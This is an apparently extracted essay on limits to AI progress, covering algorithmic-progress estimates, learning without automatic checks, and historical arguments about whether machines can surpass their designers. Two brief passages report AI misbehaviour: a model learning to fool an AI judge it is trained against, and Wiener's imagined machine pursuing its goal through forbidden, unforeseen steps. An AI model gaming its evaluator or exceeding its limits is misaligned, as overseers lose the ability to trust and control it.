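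If the result of Yue and colleagues is correct, the ceiling is whatever the pretrained model can occasionally produce, rather than human level. That may be well beyond what any single author could do, and it rises as pretraining improves.

### Work without an automatic check

The more serious restriction is that most work can't be checked automatically. Software can test a program or check the solution to an equation, but it can't grade a legal strategy, a novel or a decision about which research question to pursue. In other fields, checking is possible but slow. Finding out whether a drug helps patients, for example, takes years. For such work, the argument that human data sets the limit is still fairly strong.

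Companies are trying to make more kinds of work checkable. Epoch AI describes a growing number of start-ups that build reinforcement learning practice environments for software engineering, computer use, mathematics and finance. This shifts human effort from writing examples to writing tasks and tests, and the skill a model acquires depends on how well the tests reflect the job.

When nobody can write a test for a task, another language model can judge the work, but a model trained against a judge that is easy to fool learns to fool it. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge credited two models with more than twice as many successes as human evaluators did. Training against that judge would have rewarded a lot of work that a client would reject.

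Yet the same index is evidence, at least for now, against a hard ceiling on work that software can't check. The sixfold rise in its best success rate came on such work, including architecture and video projects. Either some of the skill that models acquire on checkable problems carries over, or developers have found other ways to train for this work. The scores are still too far below the professionals' level to show whether progress will flatten near it, as it should if the argument is right.

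No amount of rereading, averaging or reasoning can supply some kinds of knowledge, such as the side effects of a drug that nobody has tried. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI systems will at some point have to learn from the world directly, for instance from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. People have the same limit, so an AI system that designed better experiments could still get ahead of them, but only as fast as the experiments could run.

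## How fast algorithms improve, and how that adds to computing power

Suppose that reaching a certain test score takes 100 units of training compute one year and 33 the next, on the same chips. Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for this yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result, which is threefold in this example. A developer can now use less compute for the same score, or keep using 100 units and get a result that would have taken 300 with the old methods. Those 300 units are the developer's effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year.

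Published estimates of how much algorithms improve range from under twofold to about 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is statistical noise, but the estimates also measure different things that go by the same name.

### How researchers estimate the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to run old and new methods side by side. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition by re-implementing 15 open-source models. By 2019, matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the measured gain depends on the performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so the new method looks only slightly better. The old method may never reach a hard target, which makes the new one look almost infinitely better.

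Rerunning a decade of language models at full size would be far too expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/(N·e^(pt))^a + B/(D·e^(qt))^b

The variable t is the number of years since a base year. Better algorithms make each parameter count for more, at a rate p, and each token, at a rate q. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln(2)/(p + q) years. The preferred version of the model leaves out E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, which people usually round to threefold. The 95 percent interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold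 a year.

The historical record makes this hard to estimate, because methods and budgets improved together. The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho himself calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A recalculation on newer data kept the central estimate of threefold but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

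*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures progress with benchmark scores instead of text prediction, which is not what most users care about. It uses families of models that share their methods but differ in size to estimate how much capability a tenfold increase in compute adds. Any capability gain in newer models that compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress. Suppose a tenfold increase adds 10 points, and a model released a year later scores 8 points more than the old methods would have managed with its compute. The new methods are then equivalent to having 10^(8/10), or 6.3, times as much compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same 8 points are equivalent to 10^(8/5), or 40, times as much. The paper's central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across model families. That central estimate depends heavily on how much capability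 a tenfold increase in compute adds, which the paper calculates from just 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates algorithmic progress without a formula for capability. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that score with the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. But the individual lines in the main analysis range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the precise figures deserve little trust. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. One commenter who called the method unreliable still predicted a 13-fold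 fall over the following year, which suggests that threefold is too low for whatever this method measures.

The estimate measures catch-up, meaning how few resources a developer needs to match a level that somebody has already reached. A forecast of the best models depends instead on how much improved methods add to what the largest budgets can do. Catch-up is probably faster, because followers know that the result is possible and can copy methods or learn from the leader's output. Later models also tend to reason for longer, which uses inference compute that the estimate leaves out, and developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks.

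Those distortions don't explain everything. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The smaller model came out 7.5 months later, used about a tenth of the training compute, and performed better when its reasoning mode was on. Even the base versions, which lack the later training, performed about equally well. A tenfold reduction in compute over 7.5 months is equivalent to about 40-fold a year.

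Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the gain at about three- or fourfold a year: the fit by Ho and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the falling price of using open models. Training costs and usage prices can fall at quite different rates, so these sources support a threefold gain less strongly than three measurements of the same quantity would.

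### When better data counts as a better algorithm

Most of these methods count any gain that compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes between the same years cut it by a factor of 3.7.

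Multiplying those factors gives 44, but the measured gain from changing both was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the savings from separate improvements can therefore greatly overstate the total. The yearly rate is also well below threefold, and Patel and Han give several possible reasons. Their models were too small to benefit from some advances, they chose only one recipe and one collection per year, and they tested neither synthetic data nor improvements in splitting text into tokens.

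The result probably undervalues model design as well. Much of that work makes large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down as networks and computing clusters grow, but it saves no computing power in a small run. Careful selection of text may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the collections came from the same stock of web pages, so gains from better selection must eventually run out unless developers find or generate new material.

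Better data also makes it less clear what "the same capability" means. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), suggests that the older Llama 2 probably still beats the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which few people want a model to do. Part of the measured saving comes from no longer teaching models such things and focusing on the tasks that benchmarks test.

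Distillation is even harder to classify. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which often takes much less compute than training the small model from scratch to the same level. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the small model's training is counted, but a developer who trained both would use 103 percent of the larger model's compute. Distillation reproduces existing capabilities with less compute but does little to create new ones, so it belongs in estimates of how quickly others catch up with the best models and mostly not in forecasts of how good those models will be.

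Ho's own best guess, including later training, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so this rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient. That makes Ho uneasy, because the two designs are not that different. Possible explanations include better data and growth in compute.

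### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some methods that help large models a great deal do little for small ones. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, for instance, would probably have done little for GPT-2. If a method saves half the compute in a small run and nine tenths in a large one, its gain rises from 2-fold to 10-fold as compute budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything new. A study that attributes all progress to the passing of time would mistake that rise for a series of new ideas.

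In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 2 to 29 million parameters. They changed one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting weights or the way the network represents word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move away from an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

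The older type was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token after another and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on any earlier one, and nearly all current language models use it. At an easy error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. At a harder one it needed 29 times as much. When Gundlach and colleagues instead removed four later refinements from the Transformer, the gap hardly changed with size. They then extended the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023:

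| Change since 2012 | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Algorithmic innovations add up to a 2.1-fold gain a year. Two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 percent of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the same innovations might give only about a 20-fold gain in total, less than chips improved over a decade.

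The table extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, since Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP. The fit by Ho and colleagues gives a Transformer only a 6.6-fold advantage over other designs at 10^22 FLOP, with an upper limit of 28-fold, compared with 352-fold in the table. Their formula shifted the loss by a fixed proportion, so it could capture little of a gain that grows with scale, but such a large disagreement still means that the size of the gain is very uncertain. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so better settings might reduce the Transformer's advantage. The finding that this advantage grows with compute is more secure, because Gundlach and colleagues saw it within their own experiments and cite an earlier study that found it in speech models.

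Because the efficiency gain from a better algorithm can depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. A hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers shows this. They use mixture of experts, a refinement that runs only part of the network for each token and gives a constant twofold gain. As compute grows, the series becomes 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so progress by that measure is zero. A long record of exponential gains over an old method is therefore no evidence that today's methods are still improving.

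If growth in compute slows, developers lose some of these gains, because existing methods stop becoming more valuable. New methods may also become harder to find. A method that helps only at 10^25 FLOP can look useless in a small experiment. Conversely, according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

### Small models that beat larger ones

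The computer scientist Sara Hooker, by contrast, concludes from recent progress that increasing a model's size now brings weaker returns. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better, and in her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that Hooker also found smaller models outperforming larger ones across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

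Among the strongest models, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was ahead of it by about a year of frontier progress on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It used less because OpenAI had put its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to an Epoch AI article listed on *AI software progress*.

The comparisons with older models, however, vary both size and methods, because the small model is also newer. Better methods can make a small new model outperform a large old one, and a large new model better still. Testing whether size has lost its value requires comparing models that share their methods. In the two such families that Whitfill and colleagues examined, larger models still had longer time horizons, despite some flattening at the top. The growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs also counts against Hooker's argument, because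 in that case a better method increased the benefit of size.

A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula C = 6ND, that took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Its success is better evidence about how to allocate compute than about whether to use it.

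The scaling laws provide a stronger case for weakening returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that cheap models will approach the best ones even if the richest companies scale up exponentially faster. Suppose two developers start at Chinchilla's level, and one increases compute fivefold a year while the other doubles it. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the gap in their losses widens to 0.047 after about five years, then narrows to 0.013 after twenty, because both losses approach the same floor.

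This follows from the formula, but the formula covers only error in predicting text, which is a poor guide to what models can do. Hooker is right that parameter counts and compute are poor guides to capability across several years of changing methods, but her examples don't show that a larger model built with current methods would be only slightly better.

### Adding algorithms to compute

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Measured in doublings, compute supplies 59 percent of that growth. Ho and colleagues got almost the same split for 2014 to 2023. They multiplied a millionfold increase in compute by a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, although they warn that they never observed that gain directly.

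If growth in compute fell to twofold a year, somewhat below the current 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of new chips, and algorithms still improved threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of fifteenfold. On a log scale, that is two thirds of the old pace (ln(6)/ln(15) = 0.66). The more algorithms contribute, the less the slowdown matters. With Ho's guess of tenfold a year for algorithms, 77 percent of the pace would remain, but with the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured, only 56 percent would.

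Less remains if some of the algorithmic gain was a by-product of growing compute. Suppose a share s of it, on a log scale, depends on scale and slows in proportion to compute. Since ln(2)/ln(5) is 0.43, the yearly gain from algorithms becomes

3^(1 − s + 0.43s)

| Share of the gain that depends on scale | Gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Share of the old pace | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
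|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0-fold | 6.0-fold | 66% | 3.9 |
| Half | 2.2-fold | 4.4-fold | 55% | 4.7 |
| 88% | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 46% | 5.6 |
| All | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold | 43% | 5.9 |

At the old pace, a thousandfold increase takes 2.6 years. In the last row, algorithmic progress slows exactly as much as compute growth, which matches the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues. Effective compute still grows in that case, so the slowdown does not create a ceiling.

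The 88 percent comes from Gundlach and colleagues and mostly reflects one change of architecture, so it may not apply to the next few years. A rate of 16-fold or 60-fold would be wrong for this calculation, because it describes how fast followers' costs fall and includes savings that depend on a leader having trained a bigger model first.

Assuming that algorithms improve threefold every year is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found no clear decline in the rate up to 2023, but they cite a study of more than 100 families of algorithms across computer science in which many stagnated while others improved enormously. If the algorithmic gains in language models come mainly from rare changes such as the Transformer, a steady yearly rate averages out long periods of little progress and sudden jumps. Reasoning models may have been another such jump. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that on some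 benchmarks they brought about the same improvement as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or roughly two years of progress at threefold a year, though they also use more compute for every answer.

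## Whether a machine can surpass the people who designed it

If nothing can surpass its maker, AI will stop improving at human level however much computing power, data and algorithmic skill developers have. People usually put this in one line: a machine can do only what somebody put into it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Everything a machine does follows from its design.
2. Everything in the design came from the designer.
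3. A designer can put an ability into a machine only by already having that ability.
4. So a machine has no ability that its designer lacks.

The first two steps are roughly right for a machine that works in isolation. Burck (1964) gave a version of them in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, writing that a computer's conclusions "are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". But people can write down rules without knowing what follows from them. A child can learn the rules of checkers in ten minutes and still play badly, even though those rules determine the best move in every position. The argument therefore depends on its third step, the claim that designers must already have any ability they build in.

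A defender of this claim can answer that the designer has the ability in principle, since anyone could carry out the program's steps by hand given enough time. For checkers, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel (1959) estimated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. If people count as able to do whatever they could do in that much time, everyone who knows the rules is already a perfect player, and the claim rules out nothing a machine might do. The claim is false if only abilities that people can actually use count, because a pocket calculator already surpasses its designers at arithmetic.

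### Lovelace's remark and Turing's child machine

The usual source for the argument is a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. It appears in the notes she published with her translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Engine. Turing (1950) quotes her as writing that the Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is weaker than the claim that a machine cannot surpass its designers' abilities, because someone may know how to order a machine to learn a game without knowing how to play it well.

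Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew and had not ruled out a machine that could think for itself. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could too, whatever its inventors expected of it.

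Another form of the objection is that machines can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that they surprised him all the time, mostly because he hadn't fully worked out what they would do. He thought the objection came from the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next result from the earlier ones. Surprise alone is weak evidence that a machine can surpass its designers, though, since dice are surprising too. The machine also has to produce something better than its designers could have.

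Turing proposed building a thinking machine by writing a program comparable to a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards that make the machine more likely to repeat whatever it did just before them. This program would be much simpler than one with adult abilities, which he estimated would take sixty people fifty years to write by hand at his own rate of a thousand digits a day.

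He also noticed that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments can't convey more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments given. One verdict a minute for eight hours comes to 480 bits, less than a line of text. A machine that learns a great deal from rewards therefore needs a much faster source of them than a human teacher.

### Ashby's selection amplifier

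In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), challenged the designer-limit argument by asking whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He granted that a designer who supplies the rules for choosing moves limits the machine to those rules. But if the machine varies its rules at random and keeps the variations that win games, the designer doesn't need to know in advance which rules are good. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, explains that the machine's true designer is then the person together with the environment, which supplies information the person never had.

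Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, describes the mechanism in more detail. He treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing candidates is easy. He calculates that if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary code, a cubic centimetre of air produces a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The air also produces every wrong version of the equation, so the only difficulty is telling the right one from the rest.

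Ashby then compares intelligence with physical power. A stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal. A medieval engineer could have argued that this was impossible, because a machine worked by a man can't give out more work than he puts in. But the stoker breaks no law of physics, because he only moves the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal supplies the rest of the energy. In the same way, a designer can use a little selection to set up a process that does most of the selecting.

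Ashby measures selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. He imagines choosing between two plumbers, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. The secretary's selection is larger, though it picks out the same plumber, because it is made from a far larger set.

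This doesn't make the secretary more intelligent than her employer, who could have looked up the number himself. A large amount of selection counts as intelligence only if one accepts Ashby's definition. His Homeostat, a machine he had built, is a better answer to the critics. It had four electrical units that acted on one another, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the middle, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped switching when all four needles were stable. Ashby had not worked out which combinations would achieve this, so the machine found solutions that he did not have. Keeping four needles steady is a modest ability, but according to the designer-limit argument, the machine should not have been able to find even these solutions itself.

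### What the random numbers contribute

Ashby also presented his chess argument at one of the Macy conferences, the New York meetings where cybernetics took shape. The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well. They were right on both points. Random numbers contain no information about which chess moves win, and a systematic search can even take fewer trials. If only one of the Homeostat's 300,000 combinations worked, a machine that tried them in order would need about 150,000 trials on average, while one that drew them at random, with repeats, would need 300,000.

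Ashby's conclusion still holds, because it depends on how candidates are selected and hardly at all on where they come from. Whether a machine generates candidates at random or in order, it chooses which to keep based on their results, so the designer doesn't have to know the answer. Randomness does have one use, which is to protect against a badly chosen search order. The designer needs a search because they don't know which candidates are best, so an order they choose may put the best ones last.

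A stronger form of the information objection is that the rules of chess already determine the result of perfect play from every position, so a machine's games produce no result that the rules did not imply. This is true, but the machine would be limited to its designer's knowledge only if the designer knew everything the rules imply, and Turing rejected that assumption.

Time is a bigger obstacle for Ashby's method. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 100^1000 combinations, and no machine could try them all. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Most real problems fall between these extremes. Ashby points out that search is also much quicker when a small change to a candidate makes only a small change to how well it works, because the results then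 show whether the search is getting closer. Neural network training relies heavily on this property, because it adjusts the weights in small steps instead of trying random settings.

### Evolution as a maker

Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings. Ashby saw the closest formal similarity between his machine and natural selection, since both produce variations and keep the ones that work. The idea that makers cannot put more into a product than they have themselves is much older than computers. It is a premise of the argument from design, which infers from how intricate living things are that God made them.

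Anyone who accepts that human intelligence evolved must therefore give up the general principle or restrict it to makers who plan. The restriction needs a justification, because it implies that planning is a handicap. A process without foresight could produce something more intelligent than itself, but people could not, even if they copied that process.

Evolution is much weaker evidence about how long this would take, because it had billions of years and enormous populations. Turing compared changes to his child machine with mutations and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection, but he expected the experimenter to be faster. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to fix it, while evolution depends on a helpful mutation arising by chance. This is a good reason to expect the process to take less time, but it doesn't show how much less.

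### The checkers program that outplayed its programmer

Samuel's checkers program, which ran on an IBM 704, was an early practical test of whether a machine could learn to do something better than its programmer. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were possible. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It then worked backwards to choose a move, treating the opponent's reply as always the one that was worst for the program.

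The program learned partly by memorising positions along with their scores. Each stored score reflected a search three moves deep, so if the position turned up again at the end of another three-move search, the program in effect looked six moves ahead with the same amount of computation. It also learned by adjusting the weights in its scoring formula while playing games against itself. Samuel supplied a list of features that he thought might matter, but he did not specify how important each one was, or even whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage. He also chose not to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play well.

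Samuel reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play checkers better than the person who wrote it. He rated his program only a "better-than-average novice" after learning by memory alone, and he acknowledged in his 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. But the designer-limit argument is about whether a program can surpass its designer, and Samuel's program beat him with a level of skill he had never had.

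### What Wiener and Samuel disagreed about

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. Citing checkers programs like Samuel's, he wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He reported that people who had played against the programs found their tactics original, and that even the weights the programs had settled on were unforeseen.

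Wiener did not think machines were more intelligent than people overall, and he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time. He worried about machines' speed, because people may be able to understand anything a machine does, but only after it has finished. He imagined a machine trained on war games that won a war on points at the cost of the nation's survival, because the rules of the games did not match what the country wanted.

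Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel wrote this a year after reporting that a program could outplay its programmer, but the two claims are consistent. He was writing about intentions, while Wiener's claim about designers' limitations concerned performance. The checkers program's only goal was the one Samuel gave it, and it could still pursue that goal better than he could. His later comments support this reading. In a draft review from 1981, Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had considered beyond them, but he still accused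 those who shared Wiener's fears of blaming computers for human failings.

Samuel's reply therefore does not support a limit on capability. It also does not resolve Wiener's worry about control, because a machine can pursue its programmer's goal through steps the programmer did not foresee and would have forbidden.

### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel's result did not show whether learning machines could surpass the best players as well as ordinary ones. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, showed that they could in the board game Go. DeepMind had trained the original AlphaGo partly on records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random play and learned only from games against itself.

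Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to search promising continuations. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates are closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

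DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go better than any person, including its designers. After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

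Self-play overcomes the limit that Turing noticed because the rules of the game determine the rewards, so a program can learn from the results of millions of games without a human teacher. It also gives the program an opponent that improves at the same pace. A program that only imitates people has no such source of better examples. The language models that learned chess from amateurs' games never got much beyond a rating of 1500.

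### What the designer still decides

DeepMind's engineers contributed no strategy, but they chose the goal, the measure of success and the range of programs that training could produce. Each choice has a different effect on what a machine can become.

The goal determines which ability the machine acquires. Samuel had to tell his program that losing pieces was bad. If he had told it the opposite by reversing one sign, he explains, it would have played a version of checkers where the aim is to lose all your pieces, and learning would have made it better at that. A badly chosen goal can make a machine useless or dangerous, but it doesn't limit the machine to its designer's level of skill.

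The measure of success can limit how far a machine improves. If a designer judges the machine's attempts personally, it can improve only until the designer can no longer tell better attempts from worse ones. That point may be well above the designer's own ability, because judging is often easier than doing. Many people who can't write a good novel can recognise one, and a mathematician can check a proof that she would never have found. But selection by results works poorly where nobody can judge the work, or where the results take decades to become clear. So designers' limits can still matter, but the relevant one is their ability to test the work, not to do it. In Go, counting the board at the end of the game is a perfect test, so this limit never applied to AlphaGo Zero.

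The range of possible programs can also limit how much a machine improves. Samuel's scoring formula added up separate features. Suppose an advanced piece is worth +1 with another piece behind it and −1 without, while the supporting piece is worth nothing by itself. Weights that score each piece correctly on its own are −1 and 0, which add up to −1 for the pair instead of +1. Practice could not teach the program the right value unless Samuel added a feature for the combination. Designers of large neural networks choose a range of programs so wide that they don't know what most of it contains. These networks mostly avoid Samuel's problem because they form their own combinations of features during training.

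### Chollet and Yudkowsky on intelligence and civilisation

Successes at games do not impress critics who think intelligence belongs mainly to societies. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that a single human brain "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*. His evidence is that none of the billions of people who have lived has done it.

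This is weak evidence of a limit, because almost all of those people lived before computers existed and never tried. Someone in 1900 could have used the same reasoning to count everyone who had ever lived as having failed to build an aeroplane.

Chollet thinks individuals fail because most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. Even a very gifted person born 10,000 years ago would, he thinks, have had few chances to use that gift. On this view, civilisation makes AI, and Chollet accepts that it may eventually produce AI more intelligent than any single person. He denies only that such an AI could then build a better one by itself, because it would be one more contributor to a process that needs millions. His essay argues against runaway self-improvement, but it does not argue that machines cannot surpass the engineers who design them.

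Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best counterexample is Go, because human skill at Go comes from civilisation in the way Chollet describes. Players learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger opponents, and nobody who had to invent the strategy alone could beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero did invent it alone, and it surpassed every professional in three days. A single system can therefore sometimes get further on a problem than civilisation has, and Yudkowsky asks why building AI should be an exception.

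He also rejects the idea that the best human minds show the upper limit of intelligence. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people cover only a small part of the possible range. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no human could reach the Moon.

Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist, since any intelligence must be specialised for particular problems. Yudkowsky replies that the average is mostly over worlds with no patterns in them, while the real world has many. To show what generality can still mean, he uses Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability of another head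 is

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. Always giving heads a probability of 73 percent works well for only one particular coin, but the rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails strictly alternated. The theorem is compatible with these differences in generality, and it gives no reason to think that humans are the most general problem-solvers possible.

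Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his question about what makes building AI different from Go has a plausible answer. A computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation, whereas a system that designs AI has to train models to test its ideas, which takes chips and time. There is also no exact rule for determining which model is the most intelligent. These obstacles could make progress take much longer than AlphaGo Zero's three days, but they are no reason to expect it to stop at the designers' level.

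### Methods that people can keep extending

In a 2010 paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers called a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce systems that are more intelligent.

Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, and some children are more intelligent than their parents, but parents have no obvious way to make each generation more intelligent than the last. Copying a human brain in software might have the same drawback, because a better scanner would only produce a more faithful copy. Chalmers thought programming, machine learning and artificial evolution were more likely to be methods that could be extended to produce greater intelligence. A developer who has reached one level with these methods can change the program, train for longer or search more widely.

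The distinction better explains Chollet's billions of failures. Until recently, people had only one method of producing intelligent beings, and it wasn't extendible, so their record is little evidence about extendible methods.

People can test whether a method is extendible. Self-play in Go proved extendible when a larger network trained for 40 days played much better than a smaller one trained for three. Language models have also improved with more computing power and better algorithms. But a method may be extendible only up to some level, as Samuel's would have been if he had never changed his list of features. Under Chalmers's distinction, someone who believes in a ceiling would have to show that current methods stop being extendible at some point and that no other method can take over.

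### One task, most tasks, and designing AI

A machine could surpass its designers at a single task, at most tasks, or at designing AI. Samuel's program and AlphaGo Zero showed that the first is possible. Language models have since surpassed their designers at tasks well beyond games. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the research-level problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, and few of the people who built it could have solved many of them.

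Surpassing designers at most tasks is much harder, and AI systems have not done it. AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. Claude Fable 5 is far more versatile, but it still failed about five in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A developer could in theory train a separate system for every task that has a good test, but people would have to set up each new task. To surpass its designers in general, a system must either apply what it has learned to tasks nobody prepared it for or set up its own training.

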